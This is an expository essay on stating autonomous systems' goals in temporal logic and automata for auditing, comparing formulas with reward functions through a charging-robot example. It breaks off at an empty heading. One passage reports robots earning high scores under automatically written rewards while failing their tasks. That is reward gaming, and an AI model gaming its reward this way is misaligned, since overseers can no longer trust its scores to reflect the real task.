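# Logic and automata as auditable statements of an autonomous system's goals

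## Goals, behaviours and what an audit asks

Formal specification means stating what a system should do in a language with an exact mathematical meaning. Computer scientists have written such statements for programs since at least the 1970s. Some researchers now propose doing the same for the goals of autonomous systems, meaning cars, aircraft, robots and software that act without an operator choosing each step. They would use temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and automata, which describe behaviour as movement between a finite number of states. They argue that people who did not build a machine could then work out what it is meant to do and what assumptions it depends on.

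*Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) defines autonomous systems as systems that decide for themselves what to do and when to do it. Engineers build them for places too remote or dangerous for people, for work too long or repetitive for people to do well, and for tasks that need faster reactions than a human's. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) calls such a system safety-critical when a malfunction can end in disaster, such as loss of life. Driverless cars are clearly safety-critical by this definition, though robot vacuum cleaners mostly are not.

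Several parties have reason to want the goals of such a machine stated openly. Vazquez-Chanlatte's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Specifications from Demonstrations*, begins with a car turning at a busy intersection. The car has to work out what the other road users intend and what they assume. A pedestrian, for example, may be counting on two vehicles not entering the junction at once. The other road users, some of them machines, need the same information about the car. A factory worker who shares a bench with a robot arm needs similar information about the arm. A regulator has to judge a whole fleet. For human drivers, the regulator has the Highway Code and a driving test in which, as Sogokon and colleagues remark, the examiner interprets the rules and watches for violations. The examiner's view of how much care counts as "reasonable care" remains unstated.

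Vazquez-Chanlatte calls the systems that would serve all these parties "auditable", meaning that others can easily learn their high-level intent and assumptions. His talk abstract on the University of Virginia's page *Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte* adds that others should be able to analyse the goals as well as receive them. The addition matters because a company can communicate a goal in a slogan that others cannot analyse. For a regulator's purposes, a goal is auditable if someone other than the designer can work out what it permits, forbids and assumes.

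### The robot, the charger and the water

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example that can illustrate most of the ideas. A robot moves over a floor of square tiles, one tile at a time, north, south, east or west. Some tiles hold a charger, lava or water, and some are drying tiles. The robot must reach a charger and never touch lava. If it has gone through water, it must dry off before it charges.

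The water rule makes the example useful because whether the robot may step onto the charger depends on where it has been as well as where it is now. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has ever charged while wet.

### From moments to specifications

A state is everything a model of the world records about one moment; for the robot, that is the tile it stands on. An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no fact about a moment, such as "the robot is at the charger". The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives "traffic light is green" as an example and "traffic light is either green or red" as a non-example, because the truth of the second depends on two simpler statements.

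The labelling function determines which of these facts hold at each moment. It takes a state and returns the set of atomic propositions true there, so a brown tile yields "drying" and a bare tile yields the empty set. For the robot, this is a lookup from tile colour to propositions. In a car, cameras and software do the labelling, and a rule about pedestrians gives little protection when the software labels a pedestrian as a shadow.

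As the system runs, it produces a trace, which is the full sequence of observations, such as "bare floor, water, drying tile, charger". Wongpiromsarn and colleagues record a trace as a sequence of label sets, which may be infinite, whereas Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues record it as a sequence of state-action pairs up to a fixed length. Labels are enough for the robot because none of its three rules refers to an action.

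A specification sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable. Mathematically, it is the set φ of acceptable traces, or equivalently a function that returns 1 for a trace in φ and 0 for any other. Under the robot's rules, "water, drying tile, charger" gets a 1 and "water, charger" gets a 0. φ does not rank the acceptable traces, so a robot that takes an hour to reach the charger satisfies the three rules as well as one that goes straight there.

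### Policies, chance and reward

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, for example "if dry and the charger is to the left, go left". It may depend on the whole history and make some choices at random. In current systems it is often a neural network. Many policies can satisfy one specification, so a reader who knows the full goal still does not know which route the robot will take.

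The policy alone does not determine what happens, because the environment also affects the outcome. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a starting state, and the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) puts the robot on an eight-by-eight grid with wind, which pushes it one tile down with probability 1/32 whatever it tries to do.

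Even a wind this light can make it impossible to guarantee that the robot avoids the lava. Suppose that its only route runs along five tiles with lava directly below each. The chance of getting past is (31/32)⁵, about 85 per cent, so even a faultless policy would end in the lava roughly once in seven attempts. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2021) therefore measure the probability that a policy produces an acceptable trace in a given world. The specification only classifies each trace as acceptable or unacceptable, so somebody has to decide how high that probability must be.

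Fisher, Dennis and Webster address the same difficulty by proposing to verify the system's choices instead of the outcomes. They would prove that it never picks an option that, according to its own information, leads to something unsafe. A robot blown into lava by the wind would pass this test, but one that chose a short cut through lava would fail. Their method suits software in which a separate decision-making component stores its beliefs and goals in explicit, readable form. They concede that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque. For such a network, it is unclear what an inspector would compare the choices with.

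Designers usually train a policy with a reward function instead of a specification. A reward function gives a numerical score to states or actions, say 10 for the charger and −100 for lava, and training searches for a policy with the highest expected sum. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that these scores typically depend only on the current state. Such scores cannot express the water rule, because the charger tile earns 10 whether the robot arrives wet or dry. A designer can fix this by making "wet" part of the state, which is easy for one puddle. In general, though, the number of states grows exponentially with the amount of history the state must record, and the designer must know in advance which parts of the past will matter.

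### Goals and assumptions

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues count two things as parts of a specification: goals, which are what the system is to bring about or avoid, and assumptions about things outside its control. One of their examples shows why an auditor should read the two together. A robot has to keep returning to a certain region and has to go to a parking area whenever it receives a signal. The formula requires this only on the assumption that the signal is absent infinitely often. If a button jams and the signal stays on for good, the assumption fails, and the robot satisfies the formula even if it stands still.

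The charging robot's three rules assume, without saying so, that a charger is within reach, that the drying tile dries the robot, and that the colour sensor can tell red from brown. Vazquez-Chanlatte uses the word "task" for the intended behaviour together with any implicit assumptions about the world. Implicit assumptions are a problem for an audit because nobody can check a condition that isn't written down.

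### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "the program never stops with a wrong answer" is a safety property, and "the program stops" is a liveness property. In a later recollection, Lamport described these as what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

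*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives an exact definition of liveness, along with a slightly altered version of the definition of safety that Lamport had given the year before. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into an execution that satisfies it. A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into an execution that satisfies it. The paper then proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

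"Never touch lava" is a safety property, and "reach a charger" is a liveness property. The water rule is pure safety by the definition, even though it seems to order the robot to dry off. It is violated at the moment a wet robot arrives at the charger. A robot that gets wet and then wanders forever does not break the water rule, but it does violate the liveness requirement to reach a charger. Without that requirement, a robot that never left its starting tile would break no rules.

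An accurate log of a single run can prove that a robot broke a safety property, but no finite log can prove that it broke a liveness property such as "eventually reach a charger", because the robot might still reach one later. This is true even if the robot is locked in a cupboard, since the definition of liveness allows for every conceivable continuation of the run, including those the locked door makes impossible. Adding a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. If the robot must reach a charger within 200 steps, an accurate log showing that it hasn't done so by step 200 proves a violation.

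Engineers in industry use "safety" more broadly than logicians do. Sogokon and colleagues list requirements that count as safety-critical in practice but don't fit the "nothing bad happens" picture of avoiding obstacles or staying within operating limits. These include eventually reaching a required state, settling into a stable one, and not oscillating. A logician would call landing gear that never comes down a liveness failure, while an engineer would also call it a safety failure.

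### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets a statement, and validation checks whether the statement is the right one. Lecture slides from UC Irvine take their definitions from a 1984 article by software engineer Barry Boehm and summarise them as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

Suppose the robot's designer had written only two rules, about the lava and the charger. A verifier could prove that the robot obeys both in every possible run, yet the robot would still plug itself in while dripping wet. The proof would be sound, but the specification would be wrong because it doesn't forbid charging while wet. More proofs against the same two rules would not reveal the mistake. Finding it takes someone who knows that water and electricity are dangerous together and can read the rules well enough to notice what is missing.

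According to Wongpiromsarn and colleagues, verification either confirms that all possible executions satisfy the specification or returns traces that violate it, but the guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. If the real floor has a puddle that the model lacks, a successful verification doesn't guarantee that the system will meet the specification when it reaches the puddle.

### What an auditor would ask

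An auditor would first want to know what the robot's goal forbids, and even three short rules leave this in doubt. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a robot which has stepped in water must visit a drying tile before going to a charger. In a 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote instead that visits to water and to the charger "must be separated by a visit to" a drying tile. Read literally, the newer rule also stops the robot from going straight from the charger into water, which the older one allows. Presumably nobody intended a change, but an auditor with only the two English sentences could not tell.

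The auditor next asks what the goal assumes. The robot's goal assumes the unwritten conditions about chargers, drying tiles and sensors.

Two rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found an example in Singapore's official driving handbooks. One handbook advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. On a road with such a line, a car behind a badly parked van may have to break one of these rules unless the lane is wide enough. Each rule is sensible, and drivers can follow both on most roads, which is why people who write rules miss such conflicts. The robot has the same problem if water surrounds the only charger and the nearest drying tile is back on the shore. Its three rules do not contradict each other in general, but no acceptable trace exists in that room.

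The last question, which arises with every update, is whether version 2 permits anything that version 1 did not. Suppose that an engineer tidies up the water rule so that it reads "a robot that has been in water must have visited a drying tile before it charges". If a robot crosses the drying tile first, then the water, and then goes to the charger, version 2 allows it to charge while wet, because it visited a drying tile before charging. Version 1 does not. When specifications are understood as sets of traces, the question is exactly whether every trace in the new set also belongs to the old one, and a single trace like this one is enough to show that the answer is no.

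## The argument for stating goals formally, premise by premise

In his dissertation, Vazquez-Chanlatte asks what form a system should use to state its intentions, how one party should pass that statement to another, and whether the answers change when the recipient is a machine. He proposes that the system use formal specifications. In a talk abstract summarising the work, he names two advantages of these: people can reason about a goal part by part, and decades of work have gone into tools that check such statements by machine.

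He does not number his premises, but the argument needs five:

1. An auditor needs the set of acceptable behaviours, separate from any model of the world.
2. A formal language states that set unambiguously (tested in "Temporal logic and automata as languages for goals" and "Whether people can read formal goals").
3. People can combine such statements and check the parts separately (tested in "Combining specifications and components").
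4. Existing tools can answer the auditor's questions (tested in "What model checkers and specification checkers establish").
5. The statement constrains the deployed system (tested in the sections on training, on neural networks and on monitoring).

Parts of the argument are older than the dissertation. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) described verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. They also noted that formal methods typically express objectives as yes-or-no properties, while machine learning expresses them as costs or rewards. In 2017 Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used this difference to argue against rewards. Besides the trouble with history that the water rule illustrates, they objected that designers have no principled way to add together the rewards for separate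 subtasks, and that a small change in the surroundings can make a good reward produce bad behaviour. *Learning and Teaching Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, a poster by Ho, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues from the same Berkeley project, adds that people and machines need a representation they can learn and communicate.

Li, Serlin and colleagues at Boston University (2019) similarly argued, in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*, that people struggle to see what a reward function implies once the task becomes complex. They used temporal logic to specify a task in which two robot arms cook and serve hot dogs, then derived the reward from the formula automatically. Their system uses the formula and the reward together, since people read the formula and the learning algorithm uses the reward.

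### The removed charger

The case for premise 1 relies on an example in which someone removes a charger. The published version uses rewards that an algorithm learned from demonstrations, but rounder numbers show the same effect. Suppose that reaching a charger gives a reward of 10, entering a lava tile gives −3, and the robot stops once it has charged. Suppose also that the discount is 0.9, so each reward is multiplied by 0.9 for every step the robot takes to reach it.

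With a charger two steps away, the direct route is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.10. No other route is worth as much, so the robot goes straight there and stays out of the lava. Anyone watching would conclude that it avoids lava.

If that charger is removed, a safe route to the next one takes ten steps and has a discounted return of 10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.49. A shorter route takes four steps, with lava on the second, and has a return of 10 × 0.9⁴ − 3 × 0.9² = 4.13. The robot crosses the lava without any malfunction, because doing so is the best policy for its reward. The specification "reach a charger and never touch lava" rejects any trace that touches lava, on any map.

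*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests understanding such failures by treating a reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. A lava penalty of 3 was good enough when a charger was two steps away. On this view, an auditor who receives a reward function also needs a record of the situations it was designed for.

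### A large enough penalty

A defender of rewards can reply that a lava penalty of 3 was too small. If the penalty is at least 10 and the robot collects the charging reward only once, it never chooses lava on any deterministic map, where each action has a single certain result. If it touches lava at step k, it reaches the charger at step k + 1 at the earliest, so the whole route is worth at most 0.9ᵏ × (9 − 10), which is negative. Wandering over safe tiles forever is worth 0, and any safe route to a charger is worth more than 0. So the robot takes a safe route if there is one and otherwise keeps out of the lava.

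This reply is correct, because the example shows that tuned rewards are fragile, not that rewards cannot express the goal. But an auditor still has to tell a sound penalty from a fragile one. On the map above, raising the penalty to 4 would make the safe route score higher than the lava route, 3.49 to 3.32. That penalty would fail if the safe route took twelve steps, because the route would then be worth only 2.82. Keeping the penalty at 3 and raising the discount to 0.95 also makes the safe route score higher, 5.99 to 5.44, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that other discounts would have kept their own robot out of the lava. If the robot instead earned 10 for every step it spent on the charger, arriving would be worth 100 and the penalty would have to exceed 90.

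Chance complicates matters further. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares two actions on a small map. The first passes through a bad state for one step and then certainly reaches the goal. The second reaches the goal without touching a bad state, unless it slips, with probability p, into a bad state and stays there forever. The designer wants the best chance of reaching the goal without touching a bad state, so the second action is right for any p below 1.

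With a discount of 0.8 and a goal worth 1, any penalty above 0.16 per step in a bad state produces the right choice when p is 0.1, but no positive penalty does when p is 0.3. The penalty recurs on every step, so an endless stay in a bad state counts as 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 visits, and a 0.3 chance of an endless stay counts as 1.5 visits. The wrong action leads to only one visit, so raising the penalty makes the right action score even worse by comparison.

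One bit of memory fixes this. If the robot's state records whether it has ever touched a bad state, the run can count as failed from then on, and the clean action wins for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues get that bit from a formula in a variant of temporal logic. But the result is still a reward function, defined over a slightly larger state, and Vazquez-Chanlatte himself describes specifications as a class of rewards with memory. (The formal results on what rewards can express belong with the logics.)

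The defender has more theoretical support when touching an unsafe state ends the run. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proves that a large enough penalty then makes every optimal policy as safe as the environment allows. For tasks without discounting, the reward for an unsafe state must be below both R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/C, where R_min and R_max are the bounds on the ordinary rewards. D is the longest average time any policy takes to finish, and C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely. C is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as chance increasingly determines the outcome, so the necessary penalty grows without limit. The result does not cover Littman's map, because the robot there can pass through a bad state and still collect the goal reward.

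*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that, under stated conditions, some finite penalty always enforces safety and larger ones do not harm optimality, though the smallest such penalty is often impossible to compute. But larger penalties slowed learning in experiments by Nangue Tasse and colleagues. This gives designers a reason to keep the penalty small, and small penalties are the ones that need checking against each new map.

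Published rewards are not easy to check. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training cars by reward and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully stated its reward, discount, stopping conditions and time step. Without the discount, a reader cannot do the calculation even for the charging robot, which is a simpler case than a car. All eight teams that replied to the reviewers had tuned their rewards by trial and error. The 2021 review proposed eight sanity checks, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way to validate a driving reward. It also judged that one of the eight, checking whether the reward encourages undesired behaviour, is impractical to do by hand for driving.

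Researchers have since developed ways to inspect reward functions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a measure of how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours agrees with a person's, though it is only as reliable as the preferences the person reports. Reward functions are still fragile when they are written automatically. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested rewards that two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, had written for 20 robot-hand tasks. The robot earned a high score while failing the task under 10.4 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 per cent of URDP's. Those figures come from a paper that promotes a competing method.

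### Whether a goal can stand apart from the world

Premise 1 has a stronger argument than the lava example. Two parties can agree about what is acceptable and still disagree about how the world works. In Vazquez-Chanlatte's example, one agent may model time as continuous and another as a series of steps, so a path may look slightly shorter to one than to the other. Under a reward, that small difference can change which path ranks highest, but it does not change which paths are acceptable. A regulator is in a similar position, because a fleet will drive in towns that nobody modelled when the rules were written.

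Verification already separates the goal from the environment. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers often specify the environment alongside the property they want to prove, to make their assumptions explicit. They can then replace the environment and keep the property, but the verifier always needs some environment to return an answer. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. Stating the goal separately gives the auditor something stable to read, but verifying that the car will meet it still requires a model of the traffic.

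The separation also requires the parties to share a vocabulary for describing what they observe, as Vazquez-Chanlatte notes in a footnote. If one robot's sensor counts cooled crust as lava and another's does not, the same formula rejects different journeys. Seshia and colleagues similarly say that requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from other objects brings with it a set of sensors that the car uses to check that distance. The goal is therefore only as independent of the world as the labelling function, which translates observations into the shared vocabulary.

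Some goals correspond to no fixed set of traces. For "run as fast as possible", the fastest possible run depends on the track and the runner. Vazquez-Chanlatte replies that such goals often emerge from yes-or-no ones. If a runner risks losing at every moment of a race, the policy with the best chance of winning is to run as fast as possible. But the speed comes from the risk of losing, which is part of the model of the world, so an auditor who reads only "win the race" cannot tell whether to expect a sprint. Premise 1 is convincing for rules about what must and must not happen, but much less so for goals that are a matter of degree.

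### Prose, program code and network weights

Designers can also state a goal in ordinary language, or leave the auditor to work it out from the program code or from a neural network's weights, the numbers set by training.

More people can read ordinary language than any formal notation. Its looseness suits a driving test, where an examiner can use judgement, but it also led to the two versions of the water rule. Li and colleagues claim that their temporal logic is very close to plain English. If so, a formula would add precision without being much harder to read, but their paper only illustrates the claim with the hot-dog task and doesn't test it on readers.

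Program code is exact. Seshia and colleagues observe that in most traditional verification the system is a known program or circuit, and the main difficulty is reducing it to a manageable size. But code does not distinguish the goal from one way of pursuing it. If the charging robot's program always waits three steps on the drying tile, the auditor cannot tell whether three steps are necessary or the programmer chose the number arbitrarily. If the next version waits two, comparing the programs shows the change but not whether it matters. A specification would either state the waiting time or leave it open.

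Weights are also exact, since they determine how the network responds to each input, but no part of them is recognisable as a goal. Seshia and colleagues thought that a network with thousands of parameters, which is small by present standards, was hard to model even once its training had stopped. If the system keeps learning, the weights the auditor inspected are soon out of date.

Code and weights determine what the machine does, but a reader has to guess its purpose from them. Prose or a formula can state that purpose explicitly, though the statement may have no effect on the machine. A reward function has some influence on behaviour through training, although the trained policy may not be the one that maximises it. An auditor who moves from code to a formula therefore gains a readable goal but can no longer assume that it is connected to the machine's behaviour, so Premise 5 has to establish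 that connection.

### Trade-offs and wrong specifications

A second objection is that yes-or-no goals leave out trade-offs. Passengers may accept a later arrival in return for gentler braking, and a reward function can specify how much delay the gentler braking is worth. Littman and colleagues, who are critical of reward functions, say they work best when every outcome has a value in one unit, such as time, money or energy. They doubt that anyone can assign such a value to a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

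The loss matters most when no acceptable trace exists. If every route to the charger crosses lava, a robot that stays put and one that enters the lava both fail the specification and score 0. A reward with a lava penalty of 10 still keeps the robot out. The designer could restore this preference by ranking the lava rule above the charging rule, but a ranking of rules contains more information than a single set of acceptable traces.

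Vazquez-Chanlatte replies by judging behaviour in two stages. The specification first sorts behaviours into good and bad, without reference to how the world works. The model of the world then ranks them by risk. Two paths may both be good, for instance, but the one along a ledge is worse because the robot might slip. No advantage at the second stage can make up for being classed as bad at the first, so a shortcut through lava never beats a safe detour, however long the detour is.

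This handles trade-offs about the risk of failure, but it does not choose between a late arrival and hard braking if both are acceptable and equally safe. The dissertation offers some ways to model such preferences. Giving the run a small chance of ending at each step makes the robot favour short routes, and giving the robot a chance of slipping makes it keep its distance from obstacles. These put the preference in the model of the world, where someone reading the formula will not find it. Vazquez-Chanlatte accepts that specifications used in this way inherit many of the problems of rewards along with their strengths. He also mentions using the specification to set limits and a reward to govern behaviour within them, as in running as fast as possible while avoiding hurdles. That seems better for an auditor, who can read the limits without interpreting the reward's numbers.

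He does not claim that formal goals prevent mistakes. Even experts in a field find it hard to express their intentions formally, he writes, and specifying the wrong behaviour is "still possible - if not inevitable". Many systems have no specification. Seshia and colleagues say that good specifications are known to be hard to write even in fields where verification has succeeded, and they ask what one would look like for software that distinguishes people from other objects. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving. That rule is much easier to write, but it would allow the car to stop on a railway crossing.

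## Temporal logic and automata as languages for goals

Premise 2 is that a formal language states the set of acceptable behaviours unambiguously. Researchers most often use linear temporal logic (LTL) for this, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs. Its later uses include surveillance missions for robots and compliance rules for business processes (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*).

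### Reading a formula

An LTL formula combines atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators about later steps. Number the steps of a trace 0, 1, 2 and so on. An atomic proposition holds at step i if the labelling function lists it there. The temporal operators work as follows:

- X φ ("next φ") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
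- F φ ("eventually φ") holds at step i if φ holds at step i or at some later step.
- G φ ("always φ") holds at step i if φ holds at step i and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step k, where k is i or later, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including k.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. The charging robot needs four atomic propositions: lava, water, charge and dry, where "dry" means that the robot is on a drying tile. Its goal is:

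G(¬lava) ∧ F(charge) ∧ G(water → (¬charge U dry))

In English, the first clause means "at every step, the robot is not on lava". The second means "at some step, the robot is on a charger". The third means "at every step, if the robot is on water, it stays off chargers until it reaches a drying tile".

The third clause is stricter than the English rule it came from, because U requires the robot to eventually reach a drying tile. A robot that gets wet and then wanders over bare floor forever violates the clause, even though it never charges while wet. The "weak until" operator (W) drops this requirement, since φ W ψ also holds if φ holds forever. Replacing U with W turns the clause into the pure safety rule that the English sentence expressed.

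The two English versions of the water rule also have different formulas. Under both U and W, the robot may drive straight from the charger into water. The 2021 wording literally forbids this, and to express that, a designer would add the clause G(charge → (¬water W dry)). Each reading of the English has its own formula, so premise 2 holds in the sense that a formula has only one meaning. The designer could still pick the wrong formula, and here the U and W versions differ by only one letter.

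### Finite and infinite traces

Pnueli's logic describes traces that never end. That suits an operating system, but a delivery or a car journey ends. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) studies LTLf, a variant that interprets the same formulas on traces with a last step.

On a finite trace, "always" means up to the last step, and "eventually" means by the last step. "Next" needs a rule for the last step, which has no successor. As *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) explains, X φ ("next φ") is false there whatever φ is, so LTLf also has a weaker "next" operator that is true there.

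Some formulas mean different things on infinite and finite traces. On an infinite trace, G F(charge) requires the robot to keep returning to a charger forever. On a finite trace, F(charge), or "eventually charge", must hold at every step including the last, so the robot must be on a charger at the last step. This is also sufficient, because a charger at the end satisfies F(charge) at every earlier step. The formula therefore means only that the run ends on a charger. An auditor who isn't told which kind of trace a formula describes could badly misread it.

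The finite reading also makes F(charge), "eventually charge", checkable, because a complete log of a finished run can show that the robot never charged. But someone has to define when a run is finished. If the log stops at five o'clock and the robot reaches the charger a minute later, F(charge) is violated on that log but would be satisfied on a longer one.

### The robot's goal as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of possible inputs, a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and input, a starting state and a set of accepting states. It reads a trace one observation at a time and accepts the trace if it finishes in an accepting state.

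Four atomic propositions allow sixteen combinations at each step. If at most one holds at a time, only five inputs remain: bare floor, water, drying tile, charger and lava. The automaton for the robot's goal on finite traces then needs five states. "Charged" means that the robot has charged at least once, and the only accepting state is "dry, charged".

| Current state | Bare floor | Water | Drying tile | Charger | Lava |
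|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, uncharged (start) | Dry, uncharged | Wet, uncharged | Dry, uncharged | Dry, charged | Failed |
| Wet, uncharged | Wet, uncharged | Wet, uncharged | Dry, uncharged | Failed | Failed |
| Dry, charged (accepting) | Dry, charged | Wet, charged | Dry, charged | Dry, charged | Failed |
| Wet, charged | Wet, charged | Wet, charged | Dry, charged | Failed | Failed |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

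On the trace "bare floor, water, drying tile, charger", the automaton stays in "dry, uncharged", moves to "wet, uncharged", returns to "dry, uncharged" and ends in "dry, charged", so it accepts. On the trace "charger, water, charger", it moves to "dry, charged", then "wet, charged", then "failed". The robot would have met its goal if the second run had ended after the first step.

The one-proposition assumption matters because it rules out tiles with both a dryer and a charger. The until clause requires the robot to stay off chargers only before the step where "dry" holds, so a wet robot could roll onto such a tile and start charging while still wet without violating the clause. The table has no column for such a tile, and a designer who added one would have to decide whether the formula should allow this.

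Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that anyone who can understand a flow chart can understand a deterministic finite automaton, but they do not test this on readers.

### From formula to automaton

A program can derive the table from the formula by working out, after each observation, what the rest of the trace must satisfy. It mainly uses two identities. F φ is equivalent to "φ now, or F φ from the next step", and φ U ψ is equivalent to "ψ now, or both φ now and φ U ψ from the next step".

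Call the robot's whole goal Φ. After bare floor, the requirement on the rest of the trace is still Φ. After water, it is Φ together with ¬charge U dry. A drying tile then discharges the extra part and leaves Φ again, whereas a charger makes the requirement false. If the robot charges while dry, F(charge) is done with, which leaves the two "always" clauses. Stepping into water after that adds ¬charge U dry to them. These are the only requirements that can arise, and they correspond to the five states:

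- Dry, uncharged: Φ
- Wet, uncharged: Φ ∧ (¬charge U dry)
- Dry, charged: G(¬lava) ∧ G(water → (¬charge U dry))
- Wet, charged: G(¬lava) ∧ G(water → (¬charge U dry)) ∧ (¬charge U dry)
- Failed: false

The trace may end in "dry, charged" because that requirement does not need any event to happen later. Engineers call this method formula progression. The algorithm in *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) creates a new state only when the remaining formula is not propositionally equivalent to one it already has. Propositional equivalence depends only on how "and", "or" and "not" join the temporal parts, not on what the temporal operators mean. Two formulas that agree on every finite trace, such as G F(charge) and F G(charge), can therefore get separate states.

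Larger goals can produce enormous automata. For the goal "the tenth observation from the end is water", a DFA must track which of the last ten observations were water, because the sequence could end at any step. That takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), which may have several possible next states and accepts if any of its runs ends in an accepting state, needs only eleven. At each water tile, one run can treat that tile as the tenth from the end and count nine more steps. In the worst case, according to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, the NFA's size is exponential in the formula's length n and the DFA's is doubly exponential, growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5.

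The worst case seems uncommon in benchmarks. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) reports tests on 1,145 problems from a competition for tools that build controllers from LTLf formulas. The translation to DFAs exceeded a five-minute limit on 30 of them (2.6 per cent). Competition problems may not resemble a regulator's rules, so this is weak evidence about traffic law.

Recent tools avoid building the whole automaton. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) describes how they use formula progression to generate each state only when the search for a controller reaches it. This helps a designer more than an auditor who wants to see the complete transition table.

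Translating an automaton back into a formula is harder still. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives a method for deterministic automata on infinite traces, when an equivalent formula exists, but the formula's length can be triply exponential in the size of the automaton. If a company files only an automaton, the regulator may therefore have no formula short enough to read.

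### Automata for runs that never end

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. Acceptance cannot depend on the state where a run ends, because an infinite trace has no last step.

The same table works for the charging robot with this new rule. A robot that meets the goal charges at least once and dries off after every visit to water, so it is in the state "dry, charged" infinitely often. A robot that enters lava, charges while wet, stays wet forever or never charges is in that state only finitely often.

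No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises the goal "from some point on, the robot stays parked forever", written F G(parked). A nondeterministic one can, by guessing when the robot parks for good. Weinhuber and colleagues call converting nondeterministic automata on infinite traces into deterministic ones "notoriously difficult both in theory and in practice".

One way around the problem is a logic called LTLf+, which applies finite-trace formulas to the prefixes (opening stretches) of an infinite trace. A formula may have to hold on some prefix, on every prefix, on infinitely many prefixes, or on all but finitely many. The robot's goal on infinite traces requires infinitely many prefixes to satisfy its finite-trace goal, which is the Büchi rule again. Weinhuber and colleagues give the first translation of arbitrary LTL formulas into this form and prove that the overall complexity stays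 doubly exponential. The translation helps with auditing because most of the work then uses ordinary DFAs, which tools can shrink to a standard form.

### Comparing two goals

That standard form helps with the auditor's question about updates. Different DFAs can accept the same set of traces, but the smallest one is unique up to the names of its states. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that this is because two opening stretches of a trace can share a state exactly when the same continuations lead to acceptance after both. The smallest DFA has one state for each distinct set of accepted continuations, so its number of states measures how much memory the goal requires.

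An auditor can decide whether two goals are equal by minimising both DFAs, numbering their states in a fixed order and checking whether the results are identical. This works even if two companies wrote the goals as very different formulas.

An auditor can check whether one goal permits anything that another forbids by running both automata side by side and searching for a reachable pair of states in which the first accepts and the second does not. The U and W versions of the robot's goal have the same table, except that "wet, charged" is accepting only in the W version. The search examines at most 25 pairs. It finds no trace that only the U version accepts, so the W version permits everything the U version does. The W version also permits the two-step trace "charger, water", which the U version forbids.

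The same search, run on the tidied-up water rule and the W version, automatically finds the loophole and returns its shortest example, "drying tile, water, charger".

Auditors can decide equality and inclusion for LTL on infinite traces too, though without such a convenient standard form. In either case, the comparison covers only the formal statements, so it would not reveal that a new camera labels shallow puddles as bare floor.

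### Distances, deadlines and margins

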